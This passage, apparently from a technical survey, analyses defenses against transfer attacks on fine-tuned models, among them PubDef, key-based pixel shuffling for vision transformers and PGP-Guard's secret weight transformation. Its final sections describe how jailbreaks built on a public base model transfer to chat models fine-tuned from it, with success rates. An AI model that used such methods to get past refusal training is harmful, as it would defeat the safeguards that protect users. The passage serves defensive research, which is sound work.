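| Undefended | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| PubDef | none | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |

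Most of the gain comes from the noise, which raises even the undefended model from 0.2% to 66.2%. The noise also removes much of PubDef's advantage on clean images. Protecting against both transfer and query attacks lowers clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which is about four points better than adversarial training with the same noise.

### When the source is the target's own base

PubDef's sources classify images into the same classes as the target, so the owner can build an attack by raising a source's error on the correct label. The base of a fine-tuned model may have been trained on other classes, or may output only features. In that case, the owner can train a new last layer on the frozen base with the private data and attack the combined model. The owner can also attack the features directly, as an attacker without the private data would probably do. An owner could store attacks of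 both kinds.

Zheng and colleagues tested training on feature attacks with three public vision transformers, each pretrained by a different method. Their attack alters each image separately to make its features at the base model's most vulnerable layers as different as possible from the originals. They compared it with PAP, an earlier method that uses the base model to make one perturbation for all images. They fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel and tested with up to 10/255. The table gives accuracy, with the figures for ordinary fine-tuning taken from their main tests.

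| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Clean | Per-image attack | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | Ordinary | 98.62% | 8.06% | 80.29% |
| AugReg | On universal perturbations | 97.69% | 26.25% | 97.89% |
| AugReg | On per-image attacks | 90.50% | 87.75% | 90.52% |
| DINO | Ordinary | 98.77% | 25.18% | 91.57% |
| DINO | On universal perturbations | 98.28% | 24.35% | 98.36% |
| DINO | On per-image attacks | 89.08% | 88.13% | 89.72% |
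| MAE | Ordinary | 98.22% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| MAE | On universal perturbations | 96.45% | 96.25% | 97.10% |
| MAE | On per-image attacks | 96.44% | 94.52% | 93.82% |

Training on universal perturbations gave MAE excellent protection from per-image attacks, but gave AugReg and DINO little or none. This is probably because the perturbations barely harmed the ordinary AugReg and DINO models, so there was little to learn from them. Before storing a set of attacks, an owner should check that they work on an ordinarily fine-tuned model.

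Training on per-image attacks also lowered clean accuracy more than PubDef did, by 8 points for AugReg and nearly 10 for DINO. Some of the models were slightly more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests that training included too few clean images. Adding a separate loss term for clean images, as PubDef does, might recover some of the lost accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested these models only against the two attack methods used in training, so the results don't show whether the models resist other attacks or a white-box attacker.

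### Attackers who train their own surrogate

Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could probably collect images, label them using paid workers or the target model's outputs, and train a private surrogate on them. Attacks built on that surrogate might get past PubDef. The attacker could also train the surrogate with PubDef, since the method and the source models are public.

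The toy classifier suggests why this could work. If the owner and the attacker both train on the attack from the base with weights (2, 2, 1, 1), training pushes the last two weights of both models below zero. An attack on the surrogate then moves every coordinate in the same direction as a white-box attack on the target. Adding a second source whose last two weights are negative might leave the owner's last two weights at 1 and −1 and the attacker's at −1 and 1. Variety in the sources may therefore also make the target harder to copy.

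No published test seems to attack a PubDef model using surrogates that were also trained with PubDef. Nafez and colleagues came closest in their work on speech, training both the private models and the surrogates on attacks against their shared base. In their Polish test on Whisper-Medium, attacks from such a surrogate did far more damage than attacks from the base, and nearly as much as a white-box attack.

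Gains have been smaller in image tests that used adversarially trained models as both surrogates and targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine attacks against 163 target models. Against defended targets, every defended surrogate lowered accuracy more than undefended surrogates did, by at least 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 points on ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports an average gain of 6.49 points on ImageNet with robust surrogates.

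PubDef could lose much more than this. Adversarial training limits the damage from any small change to an image, so even an attacker with a perfect surrogate can do only limited damage. PubDef has no comparable limit, and its accuracy falls to zero under a white-box attack. Its protection depends on how closely an attacker's surrogate can match its remaining weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks transfer well between purifiers, a different kind of defense that tries to clean an image before a model classifies it. Attacks built through one public purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against other purifiers, with no access to them and no pixel changing by more than 4/255.

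## Fine-tuning on images scrambled with a secret key

An attacker with suitable data can repeat most of the defenses described so far and attack the copy. A secret key could prevent that, because the attacker wouldn't know which version of the defense to repeat. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) scrambled training images with a secret permutation and fine-tuned a public vision transformer on them. Attacks built on the public model then did little damage. Attacks built on a copy trained with a guessed key also did little damage to the fully fine-tuned models, but they cut two of the three LoRA versions to below 8% accuracy.

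### The four steps of the shuffle

1. Divide the image into square blocks, P pixels on a side. With P = 4, a 224-by-224 image has 3,136 blocks.
2. Use the key to generate a random ordering v of the numbers from 1 to 3P². Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a 4-by-4 block has 48 values.
3. Write out each block's values as a list b and reorder it, so that b′(k) = b(v_k).
4. Turn the reordered lists back into blocks and put the blocks back in their places.

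If a block had only four values, (10, 20, 30, 40), the ordering (3, 1, 4, 2) would turn it into (30, 10, 40, 20). Every block gets the same ordering. Values can move between colors, so a red value may become a blue one. But they stay within their block, so the picture keeps its coarse layout.

### Training and inference

The base model is ViT-B/16, pretrained on about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. It cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, and its first layer, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a list of features. MaungMaung and colleagues scrambled the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet's usual 1,000-class task with one key, then fine-tuned the model on them. Full fine-tuning trained 86.57 million weights and took about 15 hours on four graphics cards. The LoRA version trained 1.38 million weights, in the patch embedding and the attention layers, and took about 20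 hours on one card.

At inference, the system shuffles each incoming image with the same key before classifying it. When an attacker submits an ordinary-looking image that contains a perturbation, the shuffle scrambles the perturbation too.

MaungMaung and colleagues intend the defense for devices such as phones and cars, each with a different key. Someone who extracts the model from one device should be unable to use it to attack the others. In their tests, the attacker knows the method, the base model and the training data, but not the target's key or weights.

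### Accuracy against the base and against a guessed key

The attack was AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, limited to changing each pixel by at most 4/255. The undefended model's accuracy was 85.10% on clean images and 0% under attack.

| Block size | Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack from the base | Attack from a guessed-key copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
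| 8 | Full | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| 16 | Full | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| 4 | LoRA | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| 8 | LoRA | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| 16 | LoRA | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

Full fine-tuning with 4-by-4 blocks lowered clean accuracy by only 1.7 points. The LoRA model with 16-by-16 blocks was the worst of the six, because the guessed-key attack left it with almost no accuracy. An owner who tested only the attack from the public base would have picked it as the best, since it lost less than a point there.

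MaungMaung and colleagues conclude that the current LoRA models are not robust to adaptive attacks. They suspect that LoRA's change to the patch embedding doesn't fully capture the shuffle. One possible reason is that their LoRA correction has an inner dimension of 16, so it can add only about sixteen new filters to that layer. The sixteen most useful filters for the original picture are probably much the same whatever the key, so two LoRA models could end up with similar filters and weaknesses. Larger blocks scramble the input more and would make the model depend more on those filters, which fits the trend in the table, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

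The figures for attacks from the base lack a control. The undefended model's 0% is a white-box result, because the attack was built on that model. A fairer comparison would be a second ViT, fine-tuned from the same base without shuffling and attacked with the same images. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the key and how much from separate fine-tuning. The paper also names two published sources of pretrained weights without specifying which models used which. If the model used to build the attack and the target models started from different weights, the attack would look weaker than it is.

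### Why the number of keys doesn't measure security

Larger blocks allow more possible keys, but the LoRA models that used them were less accurate under the guessed-key attack. A 4-by-4 color block has 48! possible orderings, or about 1.2 × 10⁶¹. An 8-by-8 block has 192!, which is more than 10³⁵⁶, and a 16-by-16 block has 768!, more than 10¹⁸⁸⁴. Accuracy under the attack was 51.56% with 4-by-4 blocks, 7.62% with 8-by-8 blocks, and 0.73% with 16-by-16 blocks.

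(The real number of keys may also be much smaller. If the key is a 64-bit seed for a random number generator, it can produce at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ orderings, whatever the block size.)

An attacker can fool a keyed classifier without recovering its key, because a model trained with the wrong key can have gradients that point in roughly the same direction as the target's. With a good cipher, by contrast, even a nearly correct key reveals nothing about the message.

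The toy classifier with four weights shows the extreme case. Suppose the owner shuffles the input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) into (x₃, x₁, x₄, x₂) and trains on the result. Training can simply put the base's weights in the matching order, (1, 2, 1, 2), and the score is

1·x₃ + 2·x₁ + 1·x₄ + 2·x₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄

which is exactly the base's score. An attacker who guesses any of the other 23 orderings and trains in the same way gets this function too. The key stays secret and protects nothing.

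A vision transformer could do the same, because its patch embedding is linear. Let E₀ be the base's patch embedding matrix, b a patch written as a list, and Π the matrix that performs the shuffle. If fine-tuning turns E₀ into E₀Πᵀ, then

E₀Πᵀ(Πb) = E₀b

and the rest of the network receives the same features as before. This works for all three block sizes, because each divides evenly into a 16-by-16 patch. Fine-tuning evidently didn't arrive at this solution exactly, or attacks from the base would have done much more damage. But nothing in the training objective discourages it, since the function it recovers is an accurate one.

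The number of possible keys also overstates a defense's security when an attacker can tell that a guess is partly correct. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) tested pixel shuffling and bit flipping, in which the key selects half of each block's values and inverts them. A 4-by-4 block allows about 3.2 × 10¹³ bit-flipping keys. The attacker had the model's weights, started from a random key, tried swapping two positions at a time, and kept a swap if the model's accuracy improved. Ten passes over all the pairs took 11,280 trials, and attacks using the resulting key succeeded 77.76% of the time. The same search against pixel shuffling gave a success rate of only 3.70%, so a shuffle is harder to recover piece by piece.

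### Was the guessed-key attack too weak?

For all three fully fine-tuned models, the attack that used knowledge of the defense lowered accuracy less than the attack that ignored it. MaungMaung and colleagues conclude that these models resist adaptive attacks. But an attacker who knows the defense can still use the attack that ignores it, so the 4-by-4 model's accuracy against an informed attacker is at most 78.76%, not the 81.45% measured under the adaptive attack. It could be about 77% if the attacker can submit both attacked versions of each image and the two attacks fool the model on different images.

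When the attack limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the guessed-key copy was a slightly better surrogate for 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 blocks. However, all the differences were below half a point, and both attacks barely worked.

The guessed-key attack may have done poorly because it used a single copy. Some of the patterns that fool a keyed model probably depend on its key and would act as noise on a target with a different key. An attacker would want to keep only the patterns that work across keys.

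AutoAttack is also a poor choice for testing transfer. Its purpose is to test a model through that model's own gradients and outputs. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images shuffled in 4-by-4 blocks and attacked it from several surrogates, none of which used a key. Its clean accuracy was 97.03%. These are its accuracies when no pixel could change by more than 8/255:

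| Surrogate | AutoAttack | Projected gradient descent | Most damaging of four attacks on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 85.78% | 69.17% | 60.65% |
| Adversarially trained model A | 69.09% | 39.05% | 30.61% |
| Adversarially trained model B | 73.86% | 31.19% | 21.17% |

With the same ordinary surrogate, projected gradient descent caused more than twice as many new errors as AutoAttack. Using a public adversarially trained model as the surrogate did even more damage. None of these attacks required knowledge of the defense. The ViT results come from a different network and dataset, and from smaller perturbations, so the figures don't apply directly. But they suggest that 78.76% is too optimistic, even against an attacker who doesn't know about the pixel shuffling.

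### Averaging gradients over many keys

A better adaptive attack trains N copies with different guessed keys and follows their average gradient:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(fᵢ(t(x, Kᵢ)), y)

Here t(x, Kᵢ) is the image shuffled with key Kᵢ, and fᵢ is the copy trained with that key. Patterns that depend on one key tend to cancel, while patterns that work for most keys add up. This method adapts expectation over transformation, which *DRIFT* describes as a way to defeat defenses that rely on randomness.

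AprilPyone and Kiya reported an early version of this attack that used 30 keys and succeeded against pixel shuffling only 1.70% of the time. But they appear to have used all 30 wrong keys with the target's own network, which works well only with its own key, and averaging 30 poor gradients may not produce a good one. An attack that trained one substitute model with a wrong key succeeded more often, at 5.07%.

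*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, by the same three researchers (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), reports a more informative test. They froze most of a public ConvMixer network and trained only its patch embedding and last layer, once for each of five keys. The defended system picks one of the five at random for each image. Attacks that averaged over one, three and five guessed keys succeeded 8.46%, 10.93% and 14.77% of the time. Some successes may come from the system switching to a less accurate key between tests, but that wouldn't explain the rise. The rate was still climbing at five keys, and each extra copy took only one epoch to train.

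The ViT paper reports results for only one guessed key. Training a LoRA copy takes about 20 hours on one graphics card, so an attacker could train ten in a little over a week. Ten fully fine-tuned copies would take about 25 days on one card, or about six days on four.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes this attacker more formally. Its detector uses a fixed secret string of bits, and its adaptive attacker knows everything else. The attacker treats the secret as a random draw from a mixture of plausible distributions and optimizes the attack under that uncertainty. This attack is a reasonable minimum test for any keyed defense.

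### Learning a way around the key

Rusu and colleagues broke pixel shuffling completely when the attacker had the model's weights but not the key. They didn't look for the key. They put a new layer h in front of the defended classifier f, in place of the shuffle, and trained only that layer on ordinary labeled images:

minimize over h the average of L(f(h(x)), y)

For 4-by-4 blocks, the attack used one linear layer, initialized as the identity so that it left the image unchanged. After training, this layer let the classifier recognize unshuffled images. An attacker can then compute gradients through the layer and the classifier together. Using these gradients reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%, both with a limit on the change to each pixel and with a limit on the total change.

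This was a fair test, because AprilPyone and Kiya had explicitly allowed the attacker to have the weights. In the ViT paper, the attacker doesn't get the weights, but the paper also proposes putting the models on devices, where an attacker may be able to extract them. If special hardware hid only the key, this attack would be the obvious one to try, and a linear layer should be able to replace the shuffle in front of a ViT just as well.

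Results for an earlier keyed model, a ResNet-50, also indicate how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The patch-embedding paper by MaungMaung and colleagues lists the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy as 66.95% under the attack from the base model and 10.06% under the adaptive attack, and notes that they tested it under its own threat model. The ViT paper repeats the first figure but leaves the second blank.

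Rusu and colleagues proposed a replacement, LINAC, whose transformation is harder to bypass. For each image, LINAC trains a tiny network to predict the color at each pixel position. A secret seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of training. The classifier receives the tiny network's internal activations instead of the image. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.08%, and LINAC roughly doubled the computation needed for training and inference.

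Guessing keys did little against LINAC. When Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys on the defended classifier, the best gave only 57% accuracy. They then trained ten surrogate models with promising keys. Attacks from a single surrogate left the defended model with about 82% accuracy, and choosing the most effective attack from all ten left it with 75.64%. Two other attacks were much more effective. An adversarially trained surrogate lowered accuracy to 39.20%, and a learned bypass lowered it to 35.32%. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust.

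### From one key to several

Keyed inputs predate these image transformers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) shuffled the input with one secret permutation and reported that, on small, simple images, errors under attack fell from 92–100% to 9–18%. When AprilPyone and Kiya tried the method on ordinary photographs, clean accuracy was 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet, because shuffling a whole image destroys its layout.

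*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) introduced shuffling within blocks to avoid this. Larger blocks still lowered the clean accuracy of the convolutional network that AprilPyone and Kiya used. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model scored 95.45%, compared with 94.45% for 2-by-2 blocks, 91.84% for 4-by-4 and 76.22% for 16-by-16. The ViT lost only about 1.4 points between 4-by-4 and 16-by-16 blocks, probably because its patch embedding takes each whole patch as input and can adjust to any order of the values inside it.

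A single key is also weak against attackers who can send images to the defended system. They don't need to know the key, because the system applies it to whatever they send. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tried to counter such attacks by taking a vote among models with different keys and block sizes. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) found that a plain ensemble was not enough. They fine-tuned public ViTs on CIFAR-10 images shuffled in 16-by-16 blocks and tested them against two attacks, a gradient attack made without the key and the query-based Square attack.

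| Model | Clean | Gradient attack | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% |
| One keyed ViT | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% |
| Average of four keyed ViTs | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% |
| Average of three or four, chosen at random | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% |
| Average of three to five out of five, chosen at random | 98.23% | 98.18% | 80.08% |

A single keyed ViT did no better than the undefended model against the Square attack. Nearly all of the ensemble's improvement came from choosing the models at random for each answer. Random variation in the answers makes it hard for the attacker to judge which changes help, as random noise did in the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues. Testing a random ensemble of ViTs without keys would show whether the keys add anything against this attack. Iijima and colleagues also don't report an attack that repeats each query and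 averages the answers, the natural way to deal with the randomness.

The ensemble stays accurate under the gradient attack if only one key leaks. Its accuracy was 95.65% when the attacker knew one of the four keys, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four.

Transformations without a key also depend on secrecy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defenses for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when they did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. A keyed shuffle is supposed to avoid this drop by following a principle from cryptography, which is to keep the key secret even if the attacker learns the method.

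### What the hardness theory proves

To support keyed defenses, MaungMaung and colleagues cite *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019). The paper proves that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can have adversarial examples that no efficient algorithm can find.

Their proof relies on digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private signing key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Garg and colleagues start with any classifier h that has error rate α on clean inputs and is vulnerable to small changes. They then define a new task in which every input x arrives with a signature σ and the public key vk, written in an error-correcting code. The new classifier is

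h′(x, σ, vk) = h(x) if σ is a valid signature of x under vk, and "tampered" otherwise

An attacker who changes x needs a new valid signature, which is infeasible to forge. They could try to substitute their own public key, but because of the error-correcting code, they would have to change a larger share of its bits than the attack allows. An efficient attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge the signature by trying every possibility, and would then need to change only slightly more bits than an attack on h requires.

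This version counts a "tampered" answer as a success for the defender. Garg and colleagues also built a task with a classifier that must always give a label. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, while attackers with unlimited computing power do about half the time. The researchers also proved the converse, that any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

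These results don't carry over to pixel shuffling. The signatures work because whoever produces the data signs each input before the attacker can change it. A photograph sent to a private classifier has no such signature, and shuffling treats tampered and clean images the same way. The classifier in the proof also holds no secret, while a keyed model's defense depends on one. The proof limits how many bits an attacker may change, while the usual attack on images changes every pixel slightly. The proof also lets the attacker query the classifier freely, as the Square attack did with a keyed ViT.

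Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification can benefit from computational hardness. A comparable proof for shuffling would have to show that any efficient attack could also be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If the attacker has the weights, no such proof is possible for the shuffled classifier that Rusu and colleagues attacked, because a single trained linear layer was enough to defeat it.

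## Secretly transforming a language model's weights before fine-tuning

An owner can apply a secret key to a model's weights instead of its inputs. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues propose PGP-Guard, which uses a key to rearrange and rescale the weights of a public language model without changing its answers. The owner then fine-tunes the transformed copy. Jailbreaks built on the public base succeeded much less often against models tuned this way, but probably not because the key was secret.

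### Jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues started with eight public chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned each one on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The tuned models still refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly.

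Jailbreaks made with an existing attack transferred better to a fine-tuned model from its own base than from other bases. Tan and colleagues then built a stronger attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), which uses the base's internal activations to find prompts likely to also work on models tuned from it. PGP's transfer success rate, averaged over the five tuned versions of each base, ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%.

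The fine-tuning method made little difference. On Alpaca, one of the general datasets, PGP succeeded 66% to 85% of the time against models tuned with LoRA, depending on the base. Further training on human preferences lowered the range to 54% to 76%. Against two LoRA-tuned models with 70 billion weights, PGP succeeded 52% to 64% of the time. For Llama2-7b, changing the learning rate or the number of epochs barely affected the result.

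A language model judged whether each attack had worked. Two people checked 50 of the successes on one tuned model and found specific harmful content in 37. The other 13 were vague or incomplete. The published success rates therefore somewhat overstate how often an attacker gets something usable.

Jailbreaks can also transfer between models that don't share a base. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes such transfer to similarities in how models represent their inputs. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, attacks built on one base model had success rates above 60% against many models tuned from a different base. A defense that works by hiding the link between a model and its own base doesn't prevent this kind of transfer.

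### What the key changes

PGP-Guard changes both the attention block and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) found in each layer of these models. The attention block moves information between words, and the MLP processes each word separately.

A simple MLP computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ acts on each hidden unit separately. The key selects a permutation matrix P, which reorders the hidden units:

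W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

Suppose two hidden units output 2 and 5, and the next matrix multiplies them by 3 and 1, for a total of 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. If the owner swaps the units and also swaps the multipliers, the sum becomes 5 × 1 + 2 × 3, which is still 11.

In the attention block, each head compares a list of numbers called a query with lists called keys (unrelated to the secret key). It multiplies matching entries and adds up the results to get a score for each word. It then uses the scores to mix a third set of lists, the values, and passes the mixture through an output matrix. For each head, PGP-Guard draws random diagonal matrices A and B and sets

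Q′ = QA, K′ = KA⁻¹, V′ = VB, W_O′ = B⁻¹W_O

If a query entry is 3 and the matching key entry is 4, their product adds 12 to the score. Doubling the query entry and halving the key entry gives 6 × 2, which is also 12.

The secret key specifies all the permutations and scales. Each MLP in Llama2-7b has 11,008 hidden units, which can be ordered in more than 10³⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways in a single layer. The attacker has only the original base model, and Tan and colleagues argue that the tuned model develops from a different internal representation, which the attacker can't see.

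Function-preserving transformations like these could satisfy neuron-distance training without protecting the model, because rescaling could make its activations look very different from the base's. PGP-Guard uses such transformations deliberately, so its protection depends on whether fine-tuning the transformed model makes it differ from the base in ways that resist attacks.

### Transfer success and accuracy

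The table shows PGP's average transfer success rate over the five tuned versions of each base. Circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, were the most effective existing defense on average.

| Base | No defense | Circuit breakers | PGP-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 69.6% | 54.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama2-13b | 62.6% | 48.0% | 16.4% |
| Llama3-8b | 75.8% | 61.6% | 28.0% |
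| DeepSeek-7b | 89.0% | 66.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen-7b | 71.0% | 60.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 86.2% | 58.8% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-7b | 67.2% | 52.0% | 23.4% |
| Baichuan2-7b | 85.6% | 66.2% | 33.8% |

PGP-Guard cut the rate by at least half for every base, and usually by more. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text had no effect. On average, safety reminders in the prompt and extra safety examples in the training data helped less than circuit breakers.

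PGP-Guard seems to reduce the model's ordinary performance only slightly. On GSM8K, accuracy was 28.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 29.3% with PGP-Guard, and Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to normal variation between training runs. The share of valid Python code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on CodeAlpaca, and the share of code with valid syntax fell from 100.0% to 96.1% on CodeEvol. These two drops might also be due to chance, but only repeated runs could show that. Valid syntax is a low standard, since a program can parse and still do the wrong thing. On Llama2-7b, the loss on ordinary test data was nearly the same with and without the defense.

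### The model-merging defense it came from

Both changes come from PaRaMS, which Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, designed for a different problem. (Yu and Sakuma also worked on PGP-Guard.) Model merging combines several models tuned from the same base without any further training. A common method adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to each one:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ[(θ₁ − θ_base) + (θ₂ − θ_base)]

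Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two tuned models, and λ scales the changes. Someone who publishes a tuned model may not want others to take its abilities this way.

PaRaMS applies the permutation and scaling after fine-tuning, just before the owner publishes the weights. The published model works as before. But merging adds two models' weights position by position, and after the permutation, matching positions belong to unrelated hidden units. In one test with image classifiers, the merged model's accuracy on the protected task fell from 84.13% to 7.12%.

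Wei and colleagues also tested permutation and scaling separately, on a larger image model tuned to recognize cars. Average accuracy after merging was 5.90% with permutation alone, 10.92% with scaling alone and 4.99% with both. Permutation is therefore enough to stop ordinary merging, but this doesn't show that it can stop a jailbreak. Merging depends on the positions of the weights, whereas the success of a jailbreak prompt depends only on how the model responds to it.

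PaRaMS is also vulnerable to attempts to undo it. Wei and colleagues found that someone who knew the method could realign the protected weights with the public base and restore merged accuracy to 80.32%. Setting a random 10% of the weights to zero before publication limited the restored accuracy to 64.35%, but lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.46% to 96.33%. *Model Unmerging* (2025), which proposes a later defense, criticizes PaRaMS for keeping the transformation simple by using only diagonal scaling.

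More complicated transformations have not solved the problem. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) undid PaRaMS and three other defenses without needing to know which one the owner had used. On Qwen2-7B, a language model, the average score on three protected tasks was 49.10 after ordinary merging, 3.08 with PaRaMS, and 48.93 after their attack. The attack works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the public base can serve as a template for reversing the transformations. In an image model they measured, the changes from fine-tuning were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base's weights.

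These attacks require the protected weights, which an attacker would have if the model ran on their own device. PGP-Guard assumes the owner keeps the weights private. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who got them could approximate the key.

### How the key affects fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues don't analyze how the transformation affects later training. The derivation below is new and assumes that the transformation preserves the model's outputs exactly. Nobody seems to have tested its predictions on PGP-Guard.

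Write θ for all the weights of the original base and T for the transformation, so the owner starts from Tθ. The transformation preserves the model's function for any set of weights, not just the base's, so the training loss satisfies L(Tθ) = L(θ) everywhere. By the chain rule, the gradient at Tθ is T⁻ᵀ∇L(θ). The owner takes one step of gradient descent with learning rate η. Applying T⁻¹ to the result shows what that step would look like in the original model:

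T⁻¹[Tθ − ηT⁻ᵀ∇L(θ)] = θ − η(TᵀT)⁻¹∇L(θ)

An ordinary step would be θ − η∇L(θ). The only difference is the factor (TᵀT)⁻¹.

For a permutation, TᵀT is the identity matrix, so the factor disappears and the owner's step is exactly the ordinary step with the hidden units in a different order. The same is true of every later step, so the final model computes the same function as an ordinarily fine-tuned one, apart from rounding errors. This also holds for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, because Adam adjusts each weight according to that weight's own history of gradients.

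LoRA requires a small qualification because its added matrices start from random numbers, and a permutation would assign the same numbers to different hidden units. But every ordering of independent random numbers is equally likely, so the possible results and their probabilities stay the same.

Permutation alone should therefore give no protection from jailbreaks. A prompt that works on the ordinary tuned model would also work on the permuted one, whichever of the 10³⁹⁰⁰⁰ orderings the owner chose. As with shuffled images, the number of keys is a poor measure of security.

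Scaling, by contrast, changes the size of a gradient-descent step. If the owner multiplies a weight by b, its entry in (TᵀT)⁻¹ is 1/b², so the step is 1/b² times as large in the original coordinates. For example, if a weight is 2, its gradient is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1, an ordinary step reduces the weight by 0.03. If b is 4, the stored weight is 8 and its gradient is 0.075, so the step reduces it by 0.0075. Dividing by 4 to return to the original scale gives a change of 0.001875, one-sixteenth of the ordinary step.

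Adam's step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so Adam would change the stored weight by about the same amount with or without scaling. That step is about b times smaller in the original coordinates, because the owner multiplied the weight by b. The matching weight in the other matrix, which the owner divided by b, effectively takes steps b times larger. If b is 4, a query weight is trained at a quarter of the normal learning rate and the matching key weight at four times the normal rate.

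In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) proved the scaling part of this for transformers in general. No standard optimizer keeps two equivalent but differently scaled models equivalent during training if both use the same learning rate. The effect can be large. When Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained language model with 123.8 million weights, its validation loss barely changed at first, but after further training its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of a model without the rescaling. Periodically equalizing the sizes of the paired matrices brought its perplexity to within 0.02 of the other model's.

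In Kim's deliberate rescaling tests, the scales grew exponentially with depth, so they could be much more extreme than those in PGP-Guard. Tan and colleagues don't give the range from which they drew their scales, so we can't calculate how much the defense altered training.

Kim's conditions also show how to cancel the effect. If a weight is b times larger, the owner can make training follow the ordinary path exactly by multiplying that weight's learning rate by b and dividing two other Adam settings by b. An owner could also get the same model as PGP-Guard without transforming any weights, by fine-tuning the public base with a secret learning rate for each attention weight. If the scaling preserves outputs, any fall in transfer must therefore come from the uneven training, because hiding the coordinates itself has no effect.

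The transformation doesn't hide the activations that PGP uses, either. The reordered MLP and the rescaled attention block each produce the same output as before, so the activations passed between layers are identical to the base model's when fine-tuning begins and can diverge only as training changes the weights.

Changing the learning rate had little effect on PGP's success against ordinary Llama2-7b models, which is some evidence against this explanation. But those tests changed the rate for all the weights together, while PGP-Guard speeds up learning in one half of each pair and slows it in the other, so the effects on a model could differ.

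### Rotary embeddings and shared keys

The derivation assumes that scaling leaves the base model's outputs unchanged. The equations in *One Leak Away* don't guarantee this for the models it tested, because they allow a separate scale for every dimension of an attention head and leave out position encoding, the part of the model that represents word order.

All eight bases use rotary position embeddings, which group the dimensions of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle. The difference in angle between two words depends on how far apart they are. If a query pair is (1, 0), a key pair is (0, 1), and the rotation for the distance between their words turns the key into (1, 0), their score is 1.

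If the owner doubles only the first query dimension and halves the matching key dimension, the query becomes (2, 0). The key stays at (0, 1) because its first entry is zero, and it still rotates into (1, 0), so the score rises to 2. If the owner instead doubles both query dimensions and halves both key dimensions, the key becomes (0, 0.5) and rotates into (0.5, 0), so the score stays at 1.

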